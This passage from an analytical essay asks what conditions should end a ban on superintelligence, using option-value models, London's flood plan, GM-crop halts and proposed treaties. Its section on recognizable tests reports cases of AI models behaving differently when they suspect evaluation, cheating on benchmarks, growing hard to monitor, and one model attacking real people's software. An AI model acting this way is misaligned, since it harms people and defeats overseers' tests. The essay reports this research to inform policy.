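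Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A patient can refuse surgery, whereas a launch would put everyone at risk, including those who had refused. Bostrom partly answers this in his reply to Kulveit, where he says that a calculation can inform a choice without settling who should make it. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a total prohibition, so he asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. As an exit condition, a vote has the advantage that an authority can observe its result, unlike *r*, though voters would still want to know how dangerous the launch was.

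## Whether waiting produces the missing information

A regulator or the world's population, by vote, could decide on a launch more easily if someone first found out how dangerous it was. Many people defend bans because they provide time to find this out, but the time is useful only if whoever decides learns something that could change the decision.

### Option value

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible choices such as building on a wilderness that nobody could later restore. They showed that if a planner will later know more about what the wilderness is worth, the expected benefits of building now must exceed the expected costs by enough to make up for losing the chance to use that knowledge. The value of that chance, called option value, matters even to a planner with no particular dislike of risk.

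In the worked example, a successful launch is worth 1, a catastrophe −9 and a ban 0, so launching breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is 10%. If the authority puts that probability at 8%, launching is worth 0.2, so it permits the launch. Waiting one period would reduce the value of a successful launch to 0.9. But if research in the meantime will reveal for certain whether the system is safe, the authority will permit the launch only if it is. Waiting is then worth 0.92 × 0.9, or about 0.83, roughly four times as much as launching now. With this research coming, the authority should permit an immediate launch only if the probability of catastrophe is below about 1.1%.

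Without the research, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the authority should launch today. If nothing will be learned, waiting has no option value. The ban might still be right if the risk is above break-even, but then the danger is the only reason for it, and that reason will be as strong in fifty years as it is now.

Real research is somewhere between these extremes. Let λ be the share of unsafe systems that research would expose during the wait, and assume it never condemns a safe one. The authority should then launch immediately only if the probability of catastrophe is below

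0.1 / (1 + 8.1λ).

Waiting is better than launching when the risk is above 5.5% if research exposes a tenth of unsafe systems, or above 2% if it exposes half. At a risk of 8%, waiting is better once λ, the share of unsafe systems that research exposes, passes about 3%, so even weak research can justify postponing a launch that looks barely acceptable.

Ending a ban takes much stronger research. Suppose the risk is 30% and researchers use a method that exposes half of all unsafe systems. If they find nothing, the risk falls to 18%, which is still above break-even, so the ban stays. If they find a danger, it also stays. The research can't change the decision, and so has no option value, unless the method exposes at least about 74% of unsafe systems. Several weaker studies could together reach that level, provided each can detect faults that the others miss.

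### Learning with time and learning from use

Acemoglu and Lensman apply similar reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). Their model economy has many sectors, each using either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology might turn out to have harmful uses across many sectors, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how powerful that technology has become, and some cannot switch back to the old one.

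In the numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives after 20 years on average. The damage is between one and five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the new technology cannot abandon it. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and the planner discounts the future at 4%.

Society learns from each year that passes without a disaster, because it makes it less likely that one is coming. The planner therefore allows the technology in the least dangerous sectors first and in the others later. The formula gives the following schedule for two rates of improvement in the new technology.

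| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | Sectors using the technology, 2.6% improvement a year | Sectors using the technology, 3.8% improvement a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | none | none |
| 10 | 13% | none | under 1% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 77% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | all | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | all | all |

No sector adopts the slower technology for about 18 years. Adoption then accelerates because the damage the planner will risk in a sector is roughly inversely proportional to the chance of disaster. A fall in that chance from 4% to 2% therefore allows many more sectors to adopt the technology than a fall from 20% to 10%. The planner's caution comes from maximizing expected value, not from maximin or a similar rule.

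The faster-growing technology enters the first sectors sooner but takes longer to reach all of them. Full adoption takes longer partly because a more powerful technology does more damage in sectors that cannot stop using it. Also, when benefits grow almost as fast as the planner discounts them, most of their value lies far in the future, so a few years' delay loses little of it. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, adoption nearly stops. This result depends on the damage being at least as large as the technology's output. If the damage is smaller, faster growth can justify faster adoption.

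Acemoglu and Lensman also assume, mainly for simplicity, that society learns at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and examines the alternative, in which people discover harms only by using AI. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of possible uses that the regulator allows, so a regulator who allows none learns nothing in that period.

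To compare his model with the worked example, suppose that full use of AI is worth 1 per period if it is safe and −9 if it is harmful, and that the second period counts 90% as much as the first. If the regulator could not learn from the first period, it would allow full use at risks up to 10%. If it can withdraw AI after a bad first period, it should allow full use at risks up to about 17%, because it learns from the trial whether to continue.

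If the regulator can't withdraw AI, it should allow full use immediately only at risks of up to 5.5%. At a risk of 8%, the best start is to allow about 65% of uses. At 11%, where it would otherwise allow nothing, the best start is about 44%. (Two formulas in Gans's January 2024 draft contain algebra slips, so these figures come from his payoff equations instead.)

The next table shows how the prospect of learning changes the amount of AI a regulator should allow at first.

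| | AI can be withdrawn | AI cannot be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| **People learn only from use** | more | less if the regulator would otherwise allow AI; more or the same if it would otherwise refuse |
| **People learn as time passes** | no change | less or the same if the regulator would otherwise allow AI; no change if it would otherwise refuse |

The models all imply that a regulator inclined to allow an irreversible technology should hold some of it back. Their implications differ for a regulator inclined to refuse. It can keep refusing and still learn if evidence comes with time, but if evidence comes only from use, refusing means it will never find out whether it was wrong.

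### Why neither model covers extinction

Acemoglu and Lensman measure damage as lost output, and the economy in their model continues after a disaster. They leave extinction to a separate model by the economist Charles Jones. Gans also sets catastrophic harm aside and focuses on job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity threats.

In Gans's model, the main benefit of a trial is that the regulator can withdraw AI in the second period if the first goes badly. If the harm is extinction, nobody is left to withdraw it, so the argument for tolerating a 17% risk instead of 10% no longer holds. His case for learning from use is much stronger for weaker systems, whose failures people would survive.

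Acemoglu and Lensman's model has a problematic assumption, which is that a year without a disaster is evidence of safety. If nobody has built superintelligence, there would be no superintelligence disaster however dangerous the technology is. A twenty-year ban would lower the risk from 20% to 8.4%, as in their example, only if researchers had about a 5% chance each year of discovering the danger if it existed. If nobody does such research during the ban, the ban provides no evidence about the risk.

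### What researchers can study during a ban

A ban limited to superintelligence would still allow mathematical theory, experiments on weaker systems, and interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a system as it works. All three could produce evidence, but people disagree about how much of it would apply to superintelligence.

Theoretical work can be done without building a dangerous system. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records an August 2026 debate about how hard it is to align superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, thought the task was beyond current human institutions. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), strongly disagreed. If Yudkowsky is right, λ may stay close to zero for generations, and the case for a ban has to rest on the danger alone.

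Results from experiments on weaker AI systems may not carry over to stronger ones. Gans notes that laboratory findings are useful when the process under study stays the same in the outside world, which is doubtful here. According to Reed's summary of a 2026 interview, Irving thinks AI companies' alignment plans might work but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman. He wants to slow development while researchers try a much wider range of theoretical and experimental approaches.

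Christiano expresses a similar view in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He expects better grading of AI systems' work and fixes for systems that game their training to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

Trying several approaches could improve the odds. If three independent approaches each had a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 78%. The authority would still need to know which one had worked before it permitted a launch. Christiano also describes the hope that advanced AI systems will solve the alignment problem themselves during a period of very rapid progress. A ban broad enough to prevent that progress would also prevent this research, so a ban's scope partly determines how much people can learn while it lasts.

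Some kinds of safety have clearly improved. AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase, though the institute still found some way to bypass every system it tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a benchmark about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next-best model.

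The jailbreak result concerns people who misuse a system. The authority needs to know how a system behaves of its own accord, and the cheating result is closer to that, though it may partly reflect the model's ability to recognize a test.

### Tests that a system can recognize

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that alignment "is not solved" and that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In its account of the study, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test.

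A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and still behave exactly as it would otherwise, but an unsafe system might behave well only because it suspects a test. Suppose a test exposes 80% of the unsafe systems that believe the situation is real, and none of those that suspect a test. If no system suspects a test, a pass lowers a 30% risk to about 8%, which is enough to lift the ban in the worked example. If 96% of unsafe systems suspect one, the test exposes only about 3% of them, and a pass lowers the risk to 29%.

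The second figure is based on a worst-case assumption about suspicious systems, so it matters how much suspicion changes behavior. peralice tested this in one artificial environment designed to tempt models to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring behavior. The same line had little effect on its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 53% of runs with it and 57% without it. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. But if the effect is general, evaluators who make it obvious that they are testing behavior could underestimate cheating by a factor of about five.

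Interpretability could help by revealing when a model suspects a test without saying so. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an audit in which Anthropic's investigators used interpretability tools on Mythos 5.2. They found that in 43% of the transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. For three other recent Anthropic models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness improved or worsened the model's behavior. Without that estimate, the authority can't correct a test result for the awareness. Still, a tool that detects the awareness is a necessary first step toward measuring its effect.

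Bad behavior during a test is easier to interpret than good behavior. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when a model calls the situation a simulation in its reasoning.

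For now, failed tests are more informative than passed ones. Tests can raise the lowest credible estimate of the probability of catastrophe more easily than they can lower the highest, and under maxmin the ban ends only when the highest estimate falls. A test that nobody knows how to interpret can even widen the range of estimates. Tests can still be useful, but they are currently more likely to give an authority reason to extend a ban than to end it.

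### Answers that may come too late

Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He uses the figure, which he doesn't claim is precise, to express how many fundamental debates about AI safety are unresolved. He doesn't expect anyone to resolve them until it is too late to change course, so he wants to pause AI development now.

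His argument can support either a temporary ban or an indefinite one. If the answers will come too late because companies are moving faster than researchers, a pause has option value because it gives the researchers time to catch up, and the authority could reasonably expect to end it. But if the answers will come too late because only a superintelligent system can provide them, a pause of any length has no option value. In that case, the authority in the worked example would still keep the ban at a 50% risk, but it would have no reason to expect to lift it.

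His support for a wider research program suggests that he means the first kind. An authority that adopts a ban on these grounds should be able to name the questions it expects research to answer and say roughly when it expects the answers.

### London's adaptive plan

Flood planners in London know that the sea will rise but not how fast. So under the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, they maintain the existing defenses, measure what is happening, and set dates and thresholds in advance for larger decisions. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* describes a check every five years on indicators such as the condition of the defenses and the number of people and homes near the estuary. The agency also tracks the rate of sea level rise and updates the whole plan every ten years.

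The plan sets specific thresholds for the Thames Barrier, a set of movable gates that close to keep high tides out of London. According to *APSP Fact sheet 4 Options Thresholds* (2021), one threshold is an average of 50 closures a year. Another is that the water level with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year must not exceed 6.5 meters at the barrier. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that engineers cannot maintain the barrier properly if it closes too often, so it may become less reliable.

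Improvements have to be finished before the water reaches these thresholds. The planners expect to need a new or upgraded barrier by 2070, so they will choose among seven options by 2040, which leaves 30 years to design and build it. That may not be long enough. The hydrologist Hannah Cloke, quoted in *Before the flood*, points out that the present barrier took 31 years to build after the 1953 flood, and she criticizes the plan's "wait-and-see attitude".

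The reviews have changed some of the plan's dates. *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that the sea was rising at about the rate the plan had assumed, so the 2070 date did not need to move. But according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the agency brought the decision on the barrier forward from 2050 to 2040 and the deadline for adapting the defenses upstream forward by 15 years, to 2050.

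### Triggers for a ban on superintelligence

An authority could give a ban the same structure, with review dates, a list of measurements and a threshold for lifting it. A review date would also limit the endless inquiry that worried Munthe, as long as the authority had to make a decision on that date.

λ may be the best thing to measure. One team would build weaker systems with hidden faults, and a second team would try to find the faults without knowing what they were. The share of faults they found would estimate λ. Suppose the probability range is 1–30% and the second team then examines the system that developers want to launch and finds nothing. In the worked example, a maxmin authority would lift the ban if the team's success rate was at least 74%. Under minimax regret, about 44% would be enough.

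These are usable exit conditions, because the authority can announce the figure in advance and anyone can check the result. But the first team can plant only faults it has thought of, and only in weaker systems, so the success rate for a superintelligent system could be much lower.

The authority also needs a trigger for stopping again after it lifts the ban, and here the comparison with London is less encouraging. London's triggers work because the sea rises slowly and gauges record the rise decades before it overwhelms the defenses, so reaching 50 closures a year serves as an early warning. If a government needs six months to halt AI development, its trigger has to go off at least six months before control is lost.

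A trigger fails if the first clear signal is the catastrophe itself. A tide gauge that showed normal levels until London was under water would give planners no reason to act until it was too late. The same could happen with superintelligence if a system behaved well in every test and then escaped control. No threshold for observed harm would help in that case, because the first harm large enough to cross it could be the catastrophe.

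Smaller failures may well come before a catastrophe. The July 2026 incident showed a dangerous tendency in a system too weak to cause one, and an authority could treat a certain number of such incidents as a reason to stop. But the count could fall either because systems have become safer or because they have become better at hiding what they do. AISI's findings on monitoring make the second explanation hard to dismiss.

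An authority could therefore also require developers to halt whenever the second team's success rate at detecting faults fell below the level that had justified lifting the ban. That rate can fall before anyone is hurt, so it can give earlier warning than a count of accidents.

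## Genetically modified crops: precautionary halts and how they ended

The halts on genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe and the Philippines had no measurable trigger of this kind. Scientists make these crops by altering a plant's genes directly, for instance by adding a bacterial gene that makes the plant produce an insect-killing protein. Gardiner once considered GM crops a good case for applying maximin. The best-known argument for stopping them is stricter than his, because it would apply even if the odds of disaster were known to be tiny.

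### Taleb's ruin argument

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues distinguish ordinary harm from ruin. A gambler who loses half his money can win it back, but one who loses all of it cannot keep playing. Taleb and colleagues would use cost–benefit analysis for harm that stays local and reserve the precautionary principle for ruin that could spread across the world.

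Small risks of ruin add up, just as they do over a series of AI releases. If each of *n* independent exposures has a probability *p* of causing ruin, the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

At 1 in 10,000 per exposure, their example of a small risk, the probability of ruin is about 9.5% after 1,000 exposures, 63% after 10,000 and over 99% after 50,000. They conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable, because someone who has survived one exposure can give the same reasons for taking the next. They also count ruin as an infinite loss because it lasts forever, so no benefit can make up for it.

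Taleb and colleagues do not apply their precautionary rule to small-scale nuclear power. A reactor accident can do great damage, but mostly in one region. Researchers have also studied the risks extensively, so a government can weigh them against the benefits. GM crops, by contrast, can crossbreed with wild plants, after which nobody can remove the new genes. The crops had also spread through the food supply, and by 2014 they made up almost 90% of American corn and 94% of soybeans. Taleb and colleagues argue that a harmful variety from traditional breeding tends to die out locally, whereas farmers plant a GM variety over huge areas before anyone has much experience of it.

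### Objections to the argument

The total risk is lower if GM crops, like AI systems with a shared design, are either all safe or all dangerous. Suppose there is a 1% chance that they are dangerous, with each new crop then having a 1% chance of causing ruin, and that otherwise they are all harmless. The first crop still carries a risk of 1 in 10,000, but the total risk can never exceed 1%, however many crops follow. After 500 crops without ruin, the chance that the class is dangerous falls to about 1 in 15,000.

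A 1% risk of ruin may still be far too high, but it is far from near certainty. Taleb and colleagues reply that surviving many trials proves little, as in Russian roulette with very many chambers. They have a point if damage takes decades to appear, because 500 recent crops would then provide little evidence.

The main scientific objection is that the crops have a good safety record. ISAAA, a group that promotes crop biotechnology, describes in *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) a workshop it held with an industry association for Philippine judges. Nina Gloriani, a former dean of public health, told the judges that worldwide data from 2016 to 2025 confirmed no adverse health effects. She also said that the insect-killing protein in GM corn doesn't harm mammals, because they lack the gut receptors it acts on.

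Taleb and colleagues respond to this kind of evidence by arguing that knowing biology doesn't qualify someone to judge the risk, just as knowing wood doesn't qualify a carpenter to calculate the odds at roulette. This is only half right, because although we can use probability theory to work out what follows from repeating a given risk, we need biology to determine whether a gene that escapes into wild plants could make an ecosystem collapse. A gene can spread everywhere without doing harm.

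Philosophers can object that the possibility of an infinite loss would rule out almost any activity. Taleb and colleagues avoid this problem by treating some risks as practically zero, on the grounds that life has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. Their argument is reasonable, but no recent invention can have a record that long.

A halt might also be dangerous, for example by making famine more likely. Taleb and his coauthors call the famine argument deceitful and blame hunger on bad policy, noting that the United States uses more than 40% of its corn to make ethanol. They may be right about hunger, but if a halt had any chance of leading to ruin, both options would carry infinite losses, and comparing them would again give no verdict.

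The proposed halt would end only once the developers had established safety with near-certainty. Experience alone could give 95% confidence that the risk of ruin is below 1 in 10,000 per exposure only after about 30,000 exposures without ruin, which the halt prevents. The halt is therefore permanent unless theory can provide the assurance.

The argument applies more directly to superintelligence than to GM crops, because the feared outcome is itself a permanent, worldwide loss. It also doesn't depend on repeated exposure, since one launch with a 1% chance of catastrophe is about as dangerous as 100 exposures that each carry a 1 in 10,000 chance.

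### The European moratorium

In the late 1990s the European Union stopped approving new GM crops without formally deciding to. InforMEA's *European Communities — Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2006), a summary of the later court case, attributes the halt to five member states, the European Commission or both. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe it as a political decision to approve nothing until governments had agreed on stricter rules. Agreement on those rules was a kind of exit condition, but no discovery about the crops themselves would have met it.

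The United States and Canada complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003, and Argentina joined them a day later. American industry groups estimated their lost exports at about $300 million a year, according to CORDIS, the EU's research news service. According to the US trade office's chronology, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a WTO panel found in September 2006 that a moratorium had existed from June 1999 to August 2003, although the EU denied it, and had caused "undue delay". The panel also found undue delay in the handling of 24 of 27 individual products.

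The WTO panel found that the EU had broken the rules by leaving applications unfinished, which is different from refusing them. It did not decide whether GM crops were safe or whether the EU's approval system was lawful. *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, a commentary from the American Society of International Law, describes the panel's main concerns as narrow and procedural.

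The EU had approved two GM products in 2004, more than two years before the ruling, so the panel told it to correct the moratorium only "if, and to the extent that" it still existed. The parties first agreed on a deadline of November 2007, then postponed it repeatedly, in Canada's and Argentina's cases to March 2009. The United States asked for permission to retaliate in January 2008 but agreed to suspend the proceedings a month later, and USTR lists the dispute as pending. Approval did not oblige shops to stock GM foods, and Lieberman and Zito found that shoppers in the EU still could not readily buy them four years after the ruling.

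### Article 5.7 and the duty to look for evidence

Several member states had also banned particular crops that the EU had already approved. The WTO's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures, which covers food safety and the health of animals and plants, normally requires a government to base such a ban on a risk assessment. Article 5.7 makes room for provisional measures when there is too little evidence for one. Lang (2008), in *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement*, sets out the four conditions that WTO judges have drawn from it:

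- The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
- The government bases the measure on whatever pertinent information is available.
- It tries to obtain the additional information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk.
- It reviews the measure "within a reasonable period of time".

The last two conditions decided a dispute between the United States and Japan over fruit imports. Japan tried to keep out a moth by requiring exporters to test their quarantine treatment separately on every variety of apple, cherry and several other fruits. The United States argued that a 48-year-old rule could hardly be provisional. The WTO's Appellate Body held that Japan had neither looked for the missing evidence nor reviewed the rule within a reasonable time, and that failing any one condition was enough to lose the protection of Article 5.7.

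The European bans did not meet the first condition. EU scientific committees had already assessed the crops, so the panel decided that there was enough evidence for a risk assessment and that the member states should have based their bans on one.

As judges apply the research conditions, a government that stops looking for evidence can lose its right to a protective measure even though the danger is as credible as before. Lang objects to this, and would instead treat the neglect as a separate offense and order the government to do the research. The United States had opposed a similar reading, arguing that it would let governments keep provisional measures indefinitely. Lang's version seems better suited to a ban on superintelligence, since a regulator's failure to fund research is a poor reason to allow a launch, but it would work only if somebody could enforce the order.

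### The Commission's test

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), published while approvals were still blocked, states that precautionary measures should last as long as the scientific data remain "incomplete, imprecise or inconclusive" and society considers the risk too high. It sets no general time limit, because when a measure ends depends on scientific progress. But it requires continued research and periodic review, and it rejects tight budgets and political priorities as justifications for long delays.

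The Commission's wording resembles Article 5.7 but can keep a measure in place for longer, because it treats inconclusive data as a reason to continue. WTO judges ask whether the evidence is good enough for an adequate risk assessment, and an assessment can be adequate while leaving a lot of uncertainty.

Suppose that after ten years of research on superintelligence, scientists can defend a range of 1–30% for the probability of catastrophe but cannot narrow it. If judges accepted that range as an adequate assessment, a ban would no longer count as provisional under a rule like Article 5.7. The authority could still keep the ban by showing that the assessment supported it, which would be easy at 30%. Under the Commission's test, the authority could keep the ban as a precaution as long as the range stayed wide and the public found the risk too high.

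The Commission calls the judgment of whether a risk is too high "eminently political". A precautionary measure can therefore end without new science if people become willing to accept the risk, perhaps because they want the benefits more.

### The EU's new rules on gene editing

The EU has since loosened its rules for some modified plants. Its main GM legislation dates from 2001, before scientists developed what the EU calls new genomic techniques, which include precise editing of a plant's own genes. The Commission proposed separate rules for these plants in July 2023. National governments adopted the rules in April 2026, and the European Parliament approved them on 17 June (Brunton, 2026, *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*). The regulation came into force on 16 July 2026, and most of it will apply from July 2028.

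National authorities will check whether a plant's changes are similar to those that conventional breeding can produce and, if so, will treat it like any other plant. Plants with more complex modifications remain under the older law, according to the European Commission, so their developers still need a risk assessment, an authorization and a GM label. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes this as a move from regulating how breeders made a plant to regulating its final genetic make-up.

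Evidence contributed to the change, since the Commission cites advances in the science. But ERA Portal Austria's *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems* (2026) also lists food security, less dependence on imports and fair competition for European companies among the aims. The change came 25 years after the 2001 law and still doesn't cover crops that carry genes from unrelated species, which were at the center of the original dispute.

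### Eggplant and golden rice in the Philippines

Philippine courts have halted GM crops twice. Bt eggplant carries a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that protects it from insects. Greenpeace and other groups challenged its field trials in court in 2012, and the Supreme Court permanently stopped them in 2015. In *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty*, Read called this the first decision to use the precautionary principle as a decisive ground for acting against GM crops. He added that the ruling's defenders relied on the ruin argument, which he had helped write.

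The permanent halt lasted less than a year. The court set its decision aside in 2016, although nobody had shown in the meantime that the eggplant was safe. PhilRice's *SC reverses ruling on Bt 'talong' tests* reports that the judges considered the case moot because the permits had expired. The Inquirer adds that the trials had ended too.

The second halt also covered golden rice, which contains a precursor of vitamin A and could help people whose diets lack the vitamin. The government approved commercial planting in July 2021. The farmers' network Masipag and its allies petitioned against both crops in October 2022. According to IFOAM's *The Philippines Supreme Court Issues a Writ to Stop Commercial Propagation*, a campaigners' account, they argued that officials had ignored uncertainties that could mean irreversible damage to the ecosystem. The Supreme Court issued an environmental protection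 order in April 2023.

A year later the Court of Appeals revoked the permit for golden rice. Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* reports that the halt on both crops was to last until the agencies had addressed "all safety, health and legal issues". This is nominally an exit condition, but there is no list of the issues or standard for resolving them, so opponents can always raise another. The government's rice institute appealed to the Supreme Court. Manila Bulletin (2025) reported that the case was still under review that December, and that the US Department of Agriculture had warned that the country could lose critical progress on the two crops.

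The harm done by the halt depends partly on the alternatives. Taleb and colleagues point out that manufacturers can add vitamin A to ordinary foods. If those foods reach the same children, golden rice adds little and halting it does little harm. If they don't, the halt leaves some children malnourished while the judges deliberate. Similarly, success with narrow AI would reduce the benefits lost by banning superintelligence.

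Precaution has also been selective. ISAAA notes that the Philippines approved insect-resistant GM corn in 2002, and in April 2026 the country approved a GM rice with extra iron and zinc. Farmers may plant that rice but not golden rice. The obvious difference between the two is that campaigners took golden rice to court, and any difference in uncertainty seems too small to explain the different treatment.

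### What ended the halts, and what superintelligence lacks

None of these halts ended because researchers found something specified in advance. The first Philippine halt ended because the permits had expired. In Europe, the WTO ruling came too late to have restarted approvals in 2004, though the complaint may have sped them up. The governments behind the moratorium had also been waiting for stricter rules, and the dates don't show whether the complaint or the rules mattered more. Evidence had the clearest effect on the national bans, because Article 5.7 gave the complainants a way to use it.

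A ban on superintelligence would lack several things that helped to end or limit these halts. One was evidence from places without a halt. American farmers kept planting GM crops during the European moratorium, so Europeans could observe the results without taking part. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would produce no such evidence. If only some countries had a ban, they might learn from a launch elsewhere, but a catastrophe would reach them too.

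Regulators can also compare a GM plant with the conventional variety it came from and test whatever differs for toxins and allergens. A superintelligence has no familiar, safe version to use as a baseline, so an authority would have to agree on what counts as an adequate assessment before applying anything like Article 5.7.

Outside pressure would be different too. Europe faced three exporting countries that could take their complaint to a WTO tribunal. The WTO's sanitary rules don't cover AI, and under a worldwide ban no country would have a superintelligence to export. Companies and governments that wanted one would still lobby, but no treaty would require the authority to answer them with evidence.

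The Philippine court could still stop golden rice almost three years after the government had approved it. Taleb and colleagues would say that escaped genes might already be impossible to recall, but officials could at least end the planting. Revoking a permit would not stop a superintelligence that had already escaped human control.

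## Proposed bans on superintelligence and their conditions for ending

No tribunal like the one that heard the GM crops case would review a ban on superintelligence, so how the ban ends would depend mainly on its terms. Campaigners have published a short public statement and a full draft treaty, and both can be read as decision rules.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

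An authority could check both conditions with surveys, but the Statement gives no numbers. Suppose the authority uses the 10% break-even probability from the worked example. If "consensus" means that the median researcher puts the risk below 10%, the results of the 2023 survey of AI researchers already satisfied the condition, with a median of 5%. If it means that 95% of researchers put the risk below 10%, the results were far from satisfying it, because one in twenty researchers gave 70% or more. The signatories presumably meant something closer to the second reading, under which the most worried experts determine the result, much as they do under maxmin expected value.

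The wording also requires scientists to agree that developers *will* build superintelligence safely, not only that they could. A proven method would not be enough if the scientists expected some developers to skip it.

The benefits of superintelligence can affect whether the ban ends only through public opinion, since voters may care about cures as well as dangers. But the Statement requires both scientific agreement and public support, so the public could not end the ban before scientists agreed, though it could prolong the ban afterward. The Future of Life Institute's polling, which Roussel and colleagues cite, found that 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This is substantial support for a ban, but the polling doesn't show what evidence would persuade the same people to end one.

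### The draft treaty's limits

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out a complete treaty, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would prohibit training an AI system with more than 10^24 floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and could use only techniques on an approved list.

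These limits would prevent anyone from training a new model on the scale of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty makes exceptions for safe, specialized systems such as self-driving cars. Society would therefore lose fewer of AI's benefits than under a ban on all AI.

Scher and colleagues defend the low limits by comparing two mistakes. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, so a limit could be too low, which would deprive the world of some useful models, or too high, which could end in extinction. This reasoning resembles minimax regret and has the same form as the climate study's argument for rapid emission cuts.

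Their case for having a ban at all is simpler. They write that "a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable" and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They are applying a maximum acceptable risk, like Scott Aaronson's 2%. In the worked example, 10% is the break-even probability, so someone who maximizes expected value and rejects a 10% risk must think a catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as a success is good. Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their treaty, including lost benefits from AI, but don't estimate how large they are.

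The treaty also requires owners to keep any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, in a monitored facility. A cluster at that limit, running at half its peak speed, would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations. But the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. After two more years at that rate, the same unmonitored cluster could train an equally capable model in about five months. The treaty therefore restricts research on better training methods as well as training itself.

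### Duration, review and withdrawal

The treaty has unlimited duration, and its articles on review and duration contain no condition for ending it. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions in their discussion:

- a strong field of alignment research that has been solving problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
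- a cautious, globally monitored project to develop the technology

They add that world leaders may also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. The list is more informative than the Statement, because a government can see whether a monitored project exists and count how many alignment problems researchers have solved. But the solved problems would all come from weaker systems, and each government could decide for itself how many years count as a track record.

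A review conference would meet three years after the treaty takes effect and every three years thereafter. It would assess whether the treaty is achieving its purposes, but would not have to decide whether to lift the ban. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, one of the models for the draft, has held reviews every five years, and its parties have never amended it. WTO law has stricter requirements for reviewing provisional measures.

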